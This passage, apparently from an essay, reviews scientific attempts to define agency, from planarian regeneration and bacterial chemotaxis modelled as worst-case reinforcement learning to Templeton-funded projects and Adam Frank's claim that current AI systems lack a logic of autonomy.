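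Seifert, Sealander and colleagues (2023) try a more direct merger in *From reinforcement learning to agency*. The team includes the biologist Michael Levin, whose framework TAME (Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere) treats cells, tissues and organisms as nested agents with goals of different sizes. One example is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. After a brief change to the electrical pattern that stores its body plan, a planarian grows two heads whenever it is cut, although its genes have not changed. This is better evidence for a goal than a record of outcomes would be, because researchers can find and rewrite the stored target.

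Seifert and colleagues admit that TAME is still "largely qualitative". They propose to express its goals as a reward that is 0 until the system reaches its goal state and 1 when it does. The planarian would then be a learner in a Markov decision process, with a complete body as its goal state. This translation is simple, but it starts from a known goal. They don't consider this a problem, because they regard goals as interpretations that observers assign to predict and control a system.

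Their best example of what biology could add comes from work by Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola on bacteria. When many bacteria swim towards the same food, they eat it and the gradient soon disappears. Celani and Vergassola found that the bacteria's response suits the worst case instead of the average one:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_e \; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid \pi, e]$$

where $e$ is the environment. Suppose one way of swimming brings in 10 units of food in calm water and 1 in a crowd, while another brings in 5 and 3. If both conditions are equally likely, the first has the better average, 5.5 against 4. The worst-case rule favours the second, because 3 is better than 1.

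The mathematics of reinforcement learning can describe a bacterium's policy, but this doesn't show that the bacterium learned it, because natural selection could have optimised the policy instead. Seifert and colleagues reply, in effect, that reinforcement learning specifies a goal and not a method of reaching it. This view makes reinforcement learning easier to apply to cells, but it drops the requirement of learning, which Butlin considers essential to agency.

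They also simulated a simple gene circuit in *E. coli* to find out whether a cell could predict its surroundings. The brightness of one pixel in a natural video set the rate at which the gene produced messenger molecules, and the number of molecules turned out to be correlated with the pixel's later brightness. From this they suggest that even the simplest organisms might be reinforcement learners. The result is weaker than that. If $\alpha$ is the production rate and $\beta$ the rate of decay, the average number of molecules $m$ follows

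$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \alpha - \beta m$$

A bucket under a tap follows the same equation if it leaks in proportion to its water level. The level also helps predict the tap's flow if that flow changes slowly, but the bucket doesn't use the prediction to choose anything.

Other projects aim for a shared mathematical language. Baltieri and Suzuki's *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents* (2025) expresses the free energy principle, dynamical systems theory and integrated information theory (which measures how far a system is more than its parts) in one notation, and tests each against Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions. According to Ohmura and colleagues, none of the theories meets all three, though Baltieri and Suzuki think they could be used together in a single account. An earlier project funded by the Templeton Foundation, *Bayesian agents in a physical world*, studied how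 simple agents combine into complex ones.

The Templeton Foundation is now funding a Virtual Institute for the Physics of Agentic Intelligence, which it says will clarify the concepts, build mathematical models of organisational closure, viability and individuality, and study how agents produce and use semantic information. The foundation says that all known life has agency, from bacteria to humans, and that computational systems lack the "self-determined purposefulness" of natural agents. The project therefore starts with an answer to one of the questions a neutral definition would have to settle, although it leaves open whether artificial systems could become agents.

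The astrophysicist Adam Frank gave the opening talk at the first workshop, held in the week of 4 December 2026. In *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?* (2026), he borrows Francisco Varela's distinction between a logic of control, which describes a system from outside by its parts and their interactions, and a logic of autonomy, which starts from the system's own perspective. He says that today's AI "agents" are not agents because they have the wrong logic, and that scientists don't yet know how to model the right one. If scientists can't model it, it is hard to see how anyone could check that the programs lack it or that bacteria have it.
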